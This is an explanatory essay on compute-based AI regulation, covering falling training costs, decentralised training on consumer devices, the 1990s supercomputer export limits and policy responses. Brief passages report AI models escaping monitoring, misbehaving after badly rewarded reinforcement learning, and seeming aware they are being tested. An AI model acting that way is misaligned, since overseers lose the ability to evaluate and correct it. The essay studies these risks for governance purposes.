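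Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for Plan A than for most proposals. Plan A would make companies publish their algorithms, assuming that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. As backslashN points out, published algorithms become dangerous once unmonitored clusters are also large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects are easier than the plan's designers assumed, so the pause couldn't last as long.

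Even regulators who want to keep a compute threshold can't easily agree whether to raise or lower it, because the right direction depends on their aim. Epoch AI concluded from its forecasts that a regulator would have to either cope with a large number of models above any fixed threshold or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic wants to lower it to 10^25 FLOP. A threshold meant to cover only the few largest models has to rise as developers use more compute, while one meant to cover every model with a particular capability has to fall about sixfold a year. The US executive order of October 2023 introduced a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To keep covering a fixed capability, that threshold would have needed to fall to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by October 2026.

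### Phones, laptops and scattered chips

If the compute needed for training keeps falling, people might eventually train AI models on hardware that no AI rule covers. Plan A's designers estimate that someone would have to link 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world to train one frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten. Scott Alexander thinks the Chinese government might just manage this, but not in secret.

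Plan A's estimate is much higher than the 3 million laptops that Balwit's figures implied for a month-long run of 10^26 FLOP. The laptop figure didn't account for slow connections and was based on good laptops, while most of the world's devices are phones. Small devices also have little memory, so a model has to be split into many more pieces. Plan A's estimate therefore seems more realistic, though it depends on how large a frontier run is and how well the software handles millions of unreliable devices.

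Better algorithms make this less reassuring. If the compute needed for a model as good as today's leaders fell sixfold a year, the share of the world's devices required would fall from 5% to 10% now to about 1% to 2% after one year and 0.02% to 0.05% after three. With 8 billion phones and computers in the world, the number needed would fall from 400–800 million to 2–4 million over those three years. It is much easier to imagine someone enlisting that many without a government noticing.

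Evidence from real training runs is more reassuring, because the largest decentralised run so far reached only 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips in different locations. Nobody has come close to that scale with phones. If decentralised runs never grew, sixfold yearly efficiency gains would take almost four years to let them match today's leading capability. The runs will probably grow, which would shorten that time.

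Rules on compute use are nearly impossible to enforce on phones. A verifier can meter a data centre, but checking what billions of private devices compute would be the kind of surveillance that critics of compute governance fear. So if consumer hardware ever becomes good enough for dangerous training, a government would probably have to regulate the devices themselves, before people buy them.

### When ordinary computers became supercomputers

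The United States had a similar problem with its limits on exporting supercomputers. In the 1990s officials measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, an American company needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in countries such as China, Russia and India. The limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS.

Ordinary computers soon reached the export limit. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as so powerful that the government restricted its export. Buyers could also link several machines that were each under the limit into a more powerful cluster. The government raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, to 28,000 in two steps in 2000, to 85,000 in 2001 and to 190,000 in 2002, which was 27 times the limit six years earlier.

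Each time the government raised the limit, it stopped controlling computers that it had considered dangerous a few years earlier. Otherwise, it would have had to license exports of office equipment. The limits applied to possessing a machine and were easy to check, since anyone could calculate its MTOPS from its design. They still became outdated, because computers of a given speed kept getting cheaper and more common.

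AI chip limits may be going the same way. Exporters still need a licence, but officials can now consider applications to sell China chips with over four times the processing performance that triggered the 2022 rule. The reasons for this change were largely commercial and political, though.

Training compute changes much faster than supercomputers did. At sixfold a year, a 27-fold change takes less than two years instead of six. A government could raise the supercomputer limits and only security officials would object, but to keep controlling a fixed AI capability, it would have to lower its threshold repeatedly, bringing new companies under the rule each time.

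### What governments could do, and what it would cost

The simplest response is to lower the compute thresholds. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs could burden smaller developers and give better-funded ones an advantage. He notes that leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In October he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses this threshold, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big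 Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

At the 2023 cloud price used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $39 million, which few startups can afford, so the objection looks exaggerated for now. But if the price of a FLOP keeps falling 30% a year, the same run will cost about $13 million in three years, and the objection will become more plausible. A rule that applies only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would spare most startups. It would also miss a small developer with an unusually good algorithm.

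A regulator could measure something other than compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended in 2024 that regulators keep updating their thresholds and add other measures. Kaplan would track capability scores after training, how well a model escapes monitoring, and how much of AI research the AI does itself, with independent evaluators inside the company. Capability scores have one clear advantage over the limits on pre-training loss that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed, because a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before OpenAI's more capable o3. o3 did worse than GPT-4.5 on loss but scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index, against 137 for GPT-4.5.

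Capability scores are also harder to fake downwards. A developer can make its pre-training loss look worse with almost no commercial harm, since customers don't pay for low loss, but to lower its capability scores it has to make the product worse or lie. However, nobody can test a model until it has been trained. Regulators also can't test a model whose existence the developer has concealed, so they still need to know about chips and large training runs.

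Governments could **monitor more sites**. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does this from the start by covering any cluster above 16 H100s. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a run that takes 30,000 chips today would fit below even that limit in a little over four years, provided the smaller cluster had enough memory. In the meantime, the limit would burden universities, hospitals and small companies, because inspectors would have to move, meter or visit their clusters. Most of these organizations don't intend to train a leading model.

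Consumer chips would need to change only later, if at all. Under Plan A, governments would act if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its present level. According to Astral Codex Ten, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, though an AI-driven economic boom could bring the date forward. Governments could cap total production and let manufacturers trade permits, require chips to be redesigned so they can't train AI, or cap ordinary chips and leave the redesigned ones unlimited. Buyers wouldn't need a licence, but they might pay more.

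The trigger of twice the present level accounts for more devices but not for better algorithms, which could cut the number of devices needed by more than half within a year. Redesigning the devices would also be difficult, because games, photographs and small AI models use the same kind of arithmetic, and it would leave billions of older devices unchanged.

The most direct response is to limit research into better algorithms. In November 2026 California's government proposed giving the state the power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The proposal is not yet law. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested the milder step of waiting some days after training a new frontier model before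 using it for capabilities research.

A limit on algorithm research would slow the efficiency gains that undermine all the other rules. But it has the weaknesses of controlling software, which compute governance was supposed to avoid. In the United States, a ban on publishing an algorithm would face the same First Amendment arguments that judges accepted in the encryption cases. A government could more easily limit experiments than ideas, because experiments at leading companies use a lot of chips. But it would have to know the purpose of each computing job, which is the hardest thing to check about any computation.

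A poorly chosen limit could also make AI more dangerous. Kaplan warns that capping pre-training alone would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to misbehave if the reward is badly designed. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the smallest had a misbehaviour score of 3.19 and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model also seemed the most aware that it was being tested.

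### What still takes a lot of chips

All these calculations are about a single training run. The case for continuing to regulate large stocks of chips is that developers need them for much more than a single run. Kaplan argues that the size of a single run has become a poor guide to capability, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

AI developers use much of their compute for experiments. Final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024, so a developer with the same split whose final run became six times cheaper would save at most about 8% of its research compute budget. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools make engineering about 1.6 times as fast but speed up overall AI progress by only 15% to 20%. One reason is that algorithmic progress, which the essay estimates accounts for perhaps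 60% to 80% of all AI progress, also depends on compute for experiments.

If that is right, restricting chips also slows improvement in algorithms. A worldwide limit on chips would probably reduce the sixfold rate. A limit on one country would do less, because its developers could still learn from algorithms that others discovered with more chips.

Chip supply may also matter more in future. The leading developers have grown faster than the world's total computing power by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once they have a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so most chips were held by companies that a rule on leading developers might not cover. Those chips could become relevant to regulators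 as training gets cheaper.

Running a model at scale takes many chips too. By the earlier rule of thumb, 140 H100s could produce about 2.3 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day from a trillion-weight model, while Colossus 1 could produce about 3.7 billion. The larger operator can also use more compute on each answer, which is a further advantage because AISI found that models solve harder tasks with more compute. Replacing a large workforce with AI, or using it to run a whole research programme, would take more chips than a back room can hold.

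This advantage is also shrinking. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of AI output is falling about 40-fold a year, faster than chips or training algorithms are improving. Large operators benefit too, so they keep their lead, but what a small operator can do still grows quickly.

Whether large developers' lead is enough to prevent harm depends on the danger. In computer security, a large developer can use its better models to find and fix flaws before someone with 140 chips exploits them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works as well in biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped to design. An attacker may need only a few good answers, which 140 chips can generate in seconds.
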